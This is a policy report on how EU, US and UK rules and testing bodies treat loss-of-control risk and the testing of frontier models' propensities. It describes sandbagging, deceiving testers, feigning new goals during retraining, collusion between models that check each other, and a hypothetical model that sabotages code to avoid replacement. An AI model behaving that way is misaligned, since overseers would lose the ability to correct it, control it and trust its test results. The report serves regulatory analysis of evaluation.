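# Regulatory expectations for loss-of-control and propensity testing of frontier AI models

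## Capabilities, propensities and the bodies that test for them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers and a few government institutes and private research groups test them before release. Most of this testing began with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A capability is what a model can do when given a task, good tools and good prompts. Since 2025, rule-makers have also named propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and have added loss of control to the risks that developers should assess.

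The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in an unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice*, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code's list of possible sources of this risk includes both capabilities (what a model can do), such as self-replication, and propensities (what it tends to do), such as power-seeking.

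### Two ways to test for sabotage

Suppose a company wants to know how far to trust a model that writes its software. In a capability test, a researcher gives the model a codebase and instructs it to plant a flaw that a human reviewer will miss. The researcher measures how often the model succeeds and tries to raise that rate as high as possible with better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task.

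In a propensity test, the researcher gives a model ordinary work, such as speeding up a slow program. The researcher makes sabotage possible and sets up the task so that sabotage would serve a goal the model might have, such as avoiding its own replacement, but never mentions sabotage to the model. The researcher then counts how often the model sabotages the work over many runs.

A model's capability and propensity results can differ. One model may plant hard-to-detect flaws when instructed but never do so unasked, while another may try unasked but so clumsily that any reviewer would notice.

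Some developers already report capabilities and propensities separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model from Meta, gives results from three tests of biological knowledge and covers propensities under a separate heading. The only propensity it covers is lapses in honesty, where the model's output contradicts what it has learned. The report presents this as a first step, and it falls short of testing for sabotage. The report also defines unsafe propensities more narrowly than the Code defines propensities, as tendencies that emerge without being taught and that conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. The Code covers any behavioural tendency, including one that a developer trained in on purpose.

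Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is one explanation for a bad propensity, and usually the most worrying, but a tester observes only behaviour and has to infer the cause. A model that deletes a safety check may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misread a vague instruction.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out the full range of a model's behaviour. Without it, a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try very hard. Developers that have signed the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, and the Code's examples include prompt engineering, tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). The Code applies the term to propensities as well as capabilities, though testing propensities is rather different work. Pressing a model until it misbehaves mostly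 shows that it can. To learn what it tends to do, the tester has to vary the situation (the job, the stakes, the opportunity) without pushing the model towards a particular response.

An external evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model and is not part of its developer. University groups, private testing firms and government institutes all qualify. The Code has a stricter category, the "independent external" evaluator, who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A testing firm that depends on one developer's fees is external but might well not qualify as independent.

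### Why loss of control depends on both

People lose control of a model only if it acts against their direction and the action succeeds. The chance of this in any one task is roughly the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The first depends mainly on the model's propensities, and the second mainly on its capabilities and the safeguards around it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much capability and propensity each matter. If a model does a million jobs a day and attempts something harmful in one job out of 100,000, it makes ten attempts a day. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, there is a success about every three years. If half succeed, there are five a day, even though the propensity is the same. A model that always succeeds would also succeed only about once every three years if it made an attempt in one job out of a billion.

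Some evidence suggests that capability alone does not predict a model's loss-of-control score. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the evasion of monitoring, and scores a range of models on each. Overall scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, below the level that the paper treats as substantial. Larger models and models that reason at length tended to score higher, but above a certain level of capability the ranking stopped following capability, as it did for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar overall scores but markedly different mixtures of the three factors. These scores come from one framework and from models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a regulator who saw only the capability results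 would have ranked the models' risk in the wrong order.

Multiplying the factors is a simplification, because they affect each other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, criticises current evaluations for testing each property largely in isolation. It gives the example that a model may need situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances, before it can reliably "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test. Separate experiments could therefore overstate or understate the total risk.

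A developer can still accept a sufficiently weak model without any propensity test, because if no attempt could succeed, how often the model would try makes little difference to this particular risk. Capability tests are also easier to run and interpret, so it is reasonable to do them first and stop if the model clearly falls short. On similar reasoning, the Code relaxes some duties for models that, among other conditions, score no higher on capability benchmarks than a model already accepted as safe.

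The argument holds only if the tester has elicited the model's real ability and the model's surroundings do not change much afterwards, since new tools or wider access can make a hopeless attempt feasible. Sandbagging complicates the first condition, because a low capability score shows weakness only if the model was not holding back, and holding back is itself a propensity. This worry is remote for very weak models but less remote for the near-frontier models that the rules address.

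### The rules and the government testers

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI fall on developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk arising from the most capable models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training computation. Developers of models above this threshold must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET noted that the Act is vague about what "assess and mitigate" requires in practice.

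The Code fills in that detail, and signing it is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). CSET described signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act. Under the Code's own text, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories get an easier way to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. A developer that does not sign remains under the Act and must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk therefore applies whether or not its developer signs.

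Most of the large Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

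California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is also binding, but it is a disclosure statute. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for and guard against catastrophic risk. The law lets each developer choose its own standards and methods. Before the final vote, legislators removed a provision that would have required third-party audits for some systems. A developer that breaks its reporting duties or makes misleading statements faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

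The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), put its technical staff at over a hundred. The institute has expertise but cannot compel developers to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth*, a parliamentary report (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

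Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and also depends on developers' cooperation. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until late 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a September order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform.

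### The UK has not legislated

In 2024 British ministers promised a law that would place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and strengthen the institute's role. The UK government's *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeated the promise, but no such law had followed by early December 2026. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported plans for smaller changes to existing legislation on AI security threats. In November the Commons committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps.

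The government's more recent statements suggest that it does not favour compulsory testing. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models and called for an international agreement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, because a country that acted alone might lose access to the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its current early access if a new regulator were created. Reynolds also doubted that domestic legislation could slow the most advanced AI (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

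Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, disagrees and argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience partly supports his view, because most of the leading American developers signed the Code after the EU passed a binding law. However, the UK is a much smaller market, so a developer would lose less by leaving it. For now, UK AISI has access only because developers grant it, and ministers worry that developers could withdraw it.

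### From the Code to December 2026

- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code.
- 1 August 2025: News reports carry the Commission's confirmation of the Code as a compliance tool, along with the first signatories.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models take effect.
- Late September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53.
- January 2026: SB 53 comes into force.
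- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to demand information and access.
- September 2026: Trump orders the change of terminology that precedes CAISI's new name.
- 18 November 2026: The Commons committee publishes its report on the gaps in British law.
- 6 December 2026: Reynolds rejects a legal duty of independent testing before release.

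Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The important differences between these regimes are what they require someone to test, who does the testing, how much access the testers get and what follows from a bad result. Together, these show whether the rules and programmes lead people outside the developer to test for propensities or leave that to the developer's choice. Legal form does not settle this, because a binding law can leave the choice of tests to the developer, and a voluntary institute can examine a model's behaviour closely if the developer gives it access.

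## How the EU Code of Practice brings model propensities into risk assessment

The Code builds on two duties in Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". Neither duty mentions propensity tests, but the second could cover them because a propensity can be the source of a risk.

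*Recital 110* comes closer. Recitals, the explanatory preamble of an EU law, help courts and regulators interpret the articles but create no duties. *Recital 110* notes that international approaches have found a need to watch for deliberate misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". If someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, the intent is human, and a tester mainly needs to know whether the model can help. If people lose control of a model without anyone intending it, the model's own tendencies are probably part of the cause.

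The Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities. Article 3(65) limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Code's drafters therefore had to fit propensities into a definition based on capabilities.

### Loss of control is always on the list

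The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a cycle in which a Signatory (a developer that has signed the Code) identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the Signatory adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. It must complete the full cycle at least once before putting the model on the market, and again if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

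Measure 2.1 covers identification and gives risks two ways in. One is a search: the Signatory lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic for this model. The other is automatic. Four risks count as identified for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control
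- large-scale cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A Signatory therefore cannot conclude at this stage that loss of control does not apply to its model. This requirement went beyond industry practice at the time. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, found that no company's framework fully covered all four risks. Meta's framework left out loss of control.

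After defining loss of control, Appendix 1.4 lists what the risk "may emerge from". Some items are mainly tendencies: misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. The others are mainly abilities: self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation), self-replication, self-improvement, and creating or improving AI autonomously. Deception partly fits both groups, because deceiving people takes skill as well as inclination, and the Code's separate list of capabilities includes the ability to deceive.

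### The ten propensities

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk under three headings: capabilities, propensities, and a third group that covers affordances (the opportunities a model's set-up gives it, such as access to tools) and the model's surroundings. The ten propensities are:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
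3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to "hallucinate" (state false things as fact), produce misinformation or obscure sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness
8. "goal-pursuing", seeking power, or resisting changes to its goals in a harmful way
9. collusion with other AI models or systems
10. failing to coordinate with other AI models or systems, or coming into conflict with them

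A model has no legal duties of its own, so the Code defines lawlessness by comparing the model with a person in a similar position. For example, the law would forbid a human purchasing manager to pay a bribe to secure a contract, so an AI agent inclined to do so in the same role counts as lawless. The definition also covers a model that acts without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of the people it affects.

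Resistance to goal modification means a model acts to keep its current objectives when its developers try to change them. For example, it might behave during retraining as though it had adopted the new objectives, then return to the old ones afterwards. Such resistance is directly relevant to loss of control, which by definition includes losing the ability to modify a model. Only harmful resistance counts under the Code, which presumably excludes a model's refusal when a user tries to talk it out of its safety rules.

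Collusion matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another. If a model reviewing code lets through a flaw that another model planted, the check fails, even though each model might look safe when tested alone. The last item on the list can happen without cooperation or bad intent, as when two agents managing the same computer system could keep undoing each other's changes until it crashes.

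Several of the ten propensities in the Code have little to do with loss of control. Bias and hallucination, for example, mostly matter for other risks, yet CSET and AI Frontiers both use hallucination to illustrate what the Code means by a propensity. A developer who read the term the same way could measure its model's factual accuracy, report that as a propensity result and learn almost nothing about loss of control.

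The list is also less binding than it appears, because its items are only "potential" sources of risk. Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory consults the list when it searches for additional risks. Loss of control is included without that search, so the measure does not require a Signatory to assess which of the ten propensities could cause its model to escape control, and that assessment is left to the later steps.

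### Scenarios, tests and estimates

Under Measure 2.2, the Signatory writes scenarios showing how each risk could come about. It chooses how many to write and in how much detail, provided that the choice is "appropriate". This choice affects the risk modelling in Measure 3.3, which builds on the scenarios, and in practice it will often affect which tests the Signatory runs. If a Signatory's only scenario has the model copying itself to outside servers, the obvious test is whether the model can do so. A scenario in which the model quietly weakens its successor's safety tests also gives the Signatory reason to test how often the model would do this.

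Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run evaluations that are at least state of the art to assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". On its face, the "and/or" wording does not require them to cover all four.

The next part of the measure is firmer: evaluations must include open-ended testing, which explores the model without a fixed list of questions to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The Code's glossary treats whatever follows the word "including" (or a variant of it) as a required minimum, so a Signatory cannot rely on a fixed set of benchmarks alone. Open-ended testing might well reveal that a model tends to disable checks that slow it down, but a team that only probed the limits of the model's abilities would arguably comply too.

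Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm from each risk. For loss of control, this is probably the hardest step to complete without information about propensities. A developer that has measured only how often attempts succeed has to assume how often the model makes them, unless success is close to impossible. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", which can hide this assumption. AI Frontiers nevertheless considers the requirement a major advance, because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk itself.

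### Elicitation and deception during tests

Appendix 3.2 requires Signatories to minimise the risk that tests elicit too little from the model and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Their elicitation must be at least as strong as what relevant misusers could achieve. It must also match how people are expected to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

The comparison with misusers suits weapons or hacking, where the danger is a skilled person getting more out of the model than the testers did. Many loss-of-control scenarios have no misuser, so the standard for testing comes mainly from the requirement to match expected use. If customers will let the model run for hours with access to a company's servers, testing it in a chat window is not enough.

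The Code's broad definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Its example is a model that detects an evaluation and then underperforms "or otherwise undermin[es] oversight". The definition includes a model that hides an ability and arguably also one that behaves well only because it has detected the test, although the appendix names only sandbagging. Because a model may hide abilities, a Signatory has to deal with this propensity even if it wants to measure only capabilities.

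This does not quite require developers to measure deception, because they could instead try to train sandbagging out of the model before testing it. Fine-tuning is one of the techniques the appendix suggests. So far, developers' reports on elicitation seem to focus on capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2, takes its examples of varied computing budgets from cyber and CBRN tests. But the institute set out to cover dangerous-capability tests, so its indicator is weak evidence about propensity testing. Judging how far to trust good behaviour in a test is a separate, harder problem.

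### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 sets out how Signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, they define measurable levels of risk, called tiers, in advance. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other suitable metrics. Signatories may use another kind of criterion for a risk that does not suit tiers, unless it is one of the four risks that every Signatory must assess. Loss of control is one of those four, so Signatories must define capability tiers for it but can choose whether to include propensities.

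AI Frontiers describes tiers as a form of pre-commitment, in which a company decides in advance which level of capability would be unacceptable, so that it is less able to rationalize a release once the model is ready. Capability thresholds suit this purpose because they are fairly easy to state and measure. The company still chooses where to set them. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but the Code sets no comparable number. Papadatos thinks regulators should eventually set such thresholds but concedes that this is difficult while AI risk management is so young.

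Even if a model stays below a tier, the Signatory must explain how its tiers or other criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must take into account at least everything it learned during identification and analysis, including any alarming result from a propensity test. It must also leave a safety margin for possibilities such as later gains in capability, tests that drew too little out of the model, and safeguards that someone might circumvent.

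Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps.

The Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, as AI Frontiers points out, so the Code does not cover a model that a company uses solely for its own research. This gap is serious for loss of control in particular, because a model that helps to build its successor has unusually good opportunities for sabotage.

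### What changed between March and July 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) gave propensities a firmer role in several of these steps.

| Point | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Expressly includes "model capabilities and propensities" | Names no general categories; lists factors from which the risk "may emerge" |
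| List of propensities | Nine items | Ten items |
| Scenarios | At least one per risk, with its pathways to harm and its sources | An "appropriate" number, in appropriate detail |
| What tests assess | "capabilities, propensities and effects" | "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" |
| Risk tiers | Based on capabilities, propensities, outcomes, scenarios, risk estimates or a combination | Based on capabilities, with propensities as an optional addition |
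| Decision | The assessment informs the decision; unacceptable risk calls for "appropriate steps" | The Signatory proceeds only if the risks are acceptable |

The drafters made the list longer without adding a new type of propensity. They split misalignment with "human intent or values" into two items and widened the item on hallucination.

The change to the tiers is the most important one for propensity testing. Under the March draft, a developer could have defined a loss-of-control tier entirely by behaviour. The draft gave the example of a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors, though the drafters meant it only to illustrate structure and did not endorse its content. The final text still allows such a tier, but the tier must also define a level of capability.

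The final text also makes a less obvious change to the definition of loss of control. The March definition used "includes" to introduce capabilities and propensities, while the final one uses "may emerge from". Under the glossary in both versions, a list introduced by "including" is a required minimum, and the final definitions of the other three compulsory risks still use "includes". The change may only be tidier drafting, since a cause of a risk is not part of the risk, but it removed a useful argument for the view that propensity testing is compulsory.

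However, the final text has a stricter decision rule. The March draft committed Signatories to using the assessment "to inform the decision" on whether to go ahead, whereas the July text makes an acceptable result a condition of going ahead. The drafters also tied the tiers used in that decision more closely to capabilities.

In their notes in the March draft, the drafters explained some of these choices. They had limited a forecasting duty to capabilities because stakeholders found outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, harder to predict. The final Code calls for a forecast of when a developer's models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which is easier if capabilities define the tiers. This may be part of the reason for the change, but the notes predate the final wording and so cannot confirm it. The drafters also explained that they had briefly replaced "loss of control"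 with "loss of human oversight" and changed it back because stakeholders found the original clearer.

When the final text came out, the chairs and vice-chairs published a statement, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not discuss propensities. They described the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk and asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to that frontier. On this view, capability tiers follow from the Act itself.

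Critics objected to the March draft for opposite reasons. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called parts of it overly complex, inflexible and "beyond AI Act requirements". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly. It argued that the draft had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list by demanding a direct causal link between high-impact capabilities and systemic risk.

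CDT was concerned about fundamental rights, but its objection is also relevant to propensities, because a harmful tendency does not necessarily grow with capability. The drafters still kept loss of control on the compulsory list. A likely reason is that only a very capable model could escape human direction on a large scale, whatever its tendencies.

### Does the Code require propensity tests?

On one reading, propensity tests are optional. Measure 3.2 lists four things to test, joined by "and/or", and under Measure 4.1 tiers "may" use propensities. The drafting history seems to support this reading, since the March draft used "and" alone. The Act's definition of systemic risk is also based on capabilities. On this reading, a Signatory that thoroughly tests whether its model could evade oversight, and finds that it could not, has done what the Code requires.

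The other reading starts from the requirement that every Signatory assess loss of control, a risk whose listed causes include misalignment, deception and power-seeking. The Code requires tests that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of relevant research. Researchers at that forefront study what models do unprompted as well as what they can do when told. Recital (i) adds that Signatories should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a test programme that ignored half of the listed causes would serve that purpose badly.

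Some smaller provisions also support the stricter reading. The Model Report, in which a Signatory justifies to the AI Office that its model's risks are acceptable, must describe the model's "architecture, capabilities, propensities, and affordances", so it cannot omit propensities. A developer could describe them from general impressions, but a description based on no tests would be hard to defend. The methods suggested in Measure 3.2 include simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. Model organisms are especially useful for studying propensities.

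The two readings differ mainly over whether the Signatory or the risk determines the choice in "and/or". Propensity tests are optional only if the Signatory chooses. The same sentence covers four very different risks, and a test of whether a model knows how to culture a virus doesn't need a propensity component. That is a natural explanation for "and/or", so the wording need not give Signatories a free choice when the risk is loss of control.

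The stricter reading is probably better for a model with a realistic chance of causing harm if it tried. The permissive reading is right for a much weaker model, because Recital (a) accepts less than the state of the art where a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A rigorous capability test could do that, and the March draft gave the example of a test showing that a model's capabilities were insufficient.

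Even the stricter reading leaves developers with much discretion. The Code does not specify which propensities to test, in what situations, over how many trials, or what rate of bad behaviour is too high. Its recitals guide interpretation but impose no obligations by themselves. The AI Office could settle many of these testing details through guidance, which Signatories are to read alongside the Code under recital (i). In their statement, the chairs asked the AI Office to issue guidance continuously and the Commission to review the Code regularly, for instance every two years.

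### A model that sabotages in 2% of trials

In a hypothetical example of this discretion, a developer builds a model for programming and defines a loss-of-control tier that the model reaches if it can plant flaws that reviewers and monitoring software miss in at least half of its attempts. When testers instruct the model to plant such flaws, with good tools and many tries, it succeeds 12% of the time, well below the tier's 50% threshold.

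The developer also runs 1,000 trials in which the model does ordinary programming work and could damage the code to avoid being replaced. Nobody mentions sabotage. The model attempts it in 20 trials, or 2%. With that many trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

**Identification (Measure 2.1).** Loss of control is on the list regardless of the test results. The 2% result suggests that resistance to goal modification, or misalignment more generally, may be a source of this risk, although a confused model could produce some of the same behaviour.

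Under Measure 2.2, the developer should now write a scenario in which the model sabotages work that affects its own future. If the developer had considered only self-replication, the result would show that its set of scenarios was too narrow.

The result of the evaluation under Measure 3.2 belongs in the Model Report, which must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The developer must also provide individual transcripts that materially help to explain a risk, and the transcripts of the 20 sabotage attempts probably qualify.

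**Estimation (Measure 3.4).** Suppose customers give the model 10,000 jobs a month that resemble the test. At a 2% rate, it would attempt sabotage 200 times, and if 12% of those attempts succeeded, 24 acts of sabotage a month would go unnoticed. Both rates could be quite different in real use. Severity is also uncertain, because most planted flaws would do local damage without causing anyone to lose control of the model. The developer might call the risk "low" or "moderate", and the Code allows either if the reasoning is sound.

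**Acceptance (Measure 4.1).** The model has not reached the capability tier, so a developer that uses no other criterion can argue that the risk is acceptable, but it has to explain why despite the 2%. The safety margin makes this harder, because if an upgrade or better tools raised the success rate to 50%, the same tendency would produce 100 unnoticed acts of sabotage a month. A more cautious developer might have added a limit to its tier in advance, such as no more than one attempt in 1,000 trials, which this model would exceed.

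Under Measure 4.2, the first developer may release the model if its justification is sound. The cautious developer must hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might have a second model check every code change, or retrain the model until sabotage disappears from the trials. However, according to the Code, training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. If the sabotage rate then falls to zero, the model may have lost the tendency or learned to recognise the test.

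A third developer has the same model but never runs the propensity trials. Its report includes the 12% and no sign of sabotage, so it has less to explain than either of the other two. On the permissive reading, it has still complied with the Code, so developers have some reason to skip the trials. The duties to test open-endedly and to describe the model's propensities both weaken that incentive, and an attentive AI Office could ask what evidence supports the description.

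The Code's lighter treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one has the same weakness. Among other conditions, there must be no "known differences" between the two models, in propensities or other characteristics, that would materially increase the risk. The developer has to allow for uncertainty, but it may not know of any such differences if it has never tested for them.

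## When EU rules require outside testers and what access they get

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but lets them do the testing themselves. Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds the requirement for outside testers. For each systemic risk, a Signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. The Code treats loss of control as an identified systemic risk for every model, so external evaluators must always test for it. This external testing must happen before release, as part of the full assessment, but is not required for the quicker automated checks that a Signatory runs during development.

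The Code makes exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one, and for a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no explicit duty to use external evaluators. However, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, calls them "a key element" of the assessment that Article 55(1)(b) of the Act requires. Meta would presumably have to explain what it does instead of using them.

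### Who counts as independent and qualified

An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory and must reach its conclusions free of the Signatory's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom. The definition does not bar the Signatory from paying the evaluator, and the Code sets no numerical limit on the share of its income an evaluator may earn from one developer.

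The AI Office is working on a more precise test of evaluators' qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

Evaluators have proposed their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that test them, and that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. These conditions are more concrete than the Code's but may not be enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a longer standard from the same forum for overlooking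 recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with the risk that an evaluator will soften its findings so that the developer invites it back.

The Code's ban on "operational" dependence probably doesn't cover this. If it did, almost no evaluator would qualify, because they all need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The problem is probably worse for propensity tests, which leave more to judgement. If a model deletes a log file during a task, the evaluator has to decide whether it was hiding something or tidying up, and an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to choose the more favourable interpretation.

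To be qualified, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The Code does not define expertise in loss of control, so a team that has only measured self-replication might well count as expert. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the AI Office's July workshop listed evaluating propensities, alongside capabilities, as relevant experience. This suggests that the AI Office sees both as part of an evaluator's work, though the notice only set criteria for attending the workshop.

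### What evaluators get, and what propensity tests need

Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluation teams must have, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outsiders.

| What evaluators get | Use in a propensity test |
|---|---|
| Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers | Can show why the model took a step, and whether it suspected a test |
| Model internals: activations (the signals inside a model as it runs), gradients (how its output would shift if its parameters changed) and logits (raw scores for each possible next word) | May reveal concealment that the written reasoning omits; logits help to estimate the chance of rare actions |
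| The version with the fewest safeguards | Shows what safety training changed, but is mainly for capability tests |
| The model's specification and system prompt (its standing instructions) | Let the evaluator reproduce normal use and compare behaviour with what the developer intended |
| Relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | Can show whether the model has trained on similar scenarios |
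| Enough time, with at least 20 business days suitable for most tests | Allows for building and debugging realistic scenarios |
| Computing budget, staff and engineering support | Allow many long runs, in parallel if necessary |

Access to reasoning traces probably matters most for propensity tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on draft EU rules, described a case in which testers could not have detected a model's deliberate underperformance without access to its internal reasoning. It added that external evaluators typically get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot examine the model's internals.

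The version with the fewest safeguards is less useful for propensity tests than for capability tests. When evaluators test whether a model can help to make a weapon, removing its refusals reveals capabilities that the refusals would hide. In a propensity test, the evaluator mainly wants to know how the model that customers will use behaves, and a version with fewer safeguards may have different tendencies. Testing both is best, because a difference between them shows how much the model's good behaviour depends on the safeguards.

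Time and computing power can also limit what a propensity test finds. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a sabotage attempt to be 95% confident that a model attempts sabotage in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. If each run is an hour-long office task, this would take 125 days running one at a time, or just over six days running 20 at once. The appendix therefore helps by requiring a budget for long and parallel runs, although evaluators also have to design the scenarios and read the results within the 20 business days.

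Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. This rule matters especially for propensity tests because a developer that kept the scenarios could train its next model on them, and that model might then behave well only in those scenarios.

Developers must provide much of this access only "as appropriate", so a developer could plausibly argue that an evaluator doesn't need activations or gradients to test whether a model can copy itself to another server. Withholding them would be harder to justify in a test for deception. Security rules also limit access, because people with access to unreleased model parameters may have to pass background checks.

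### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

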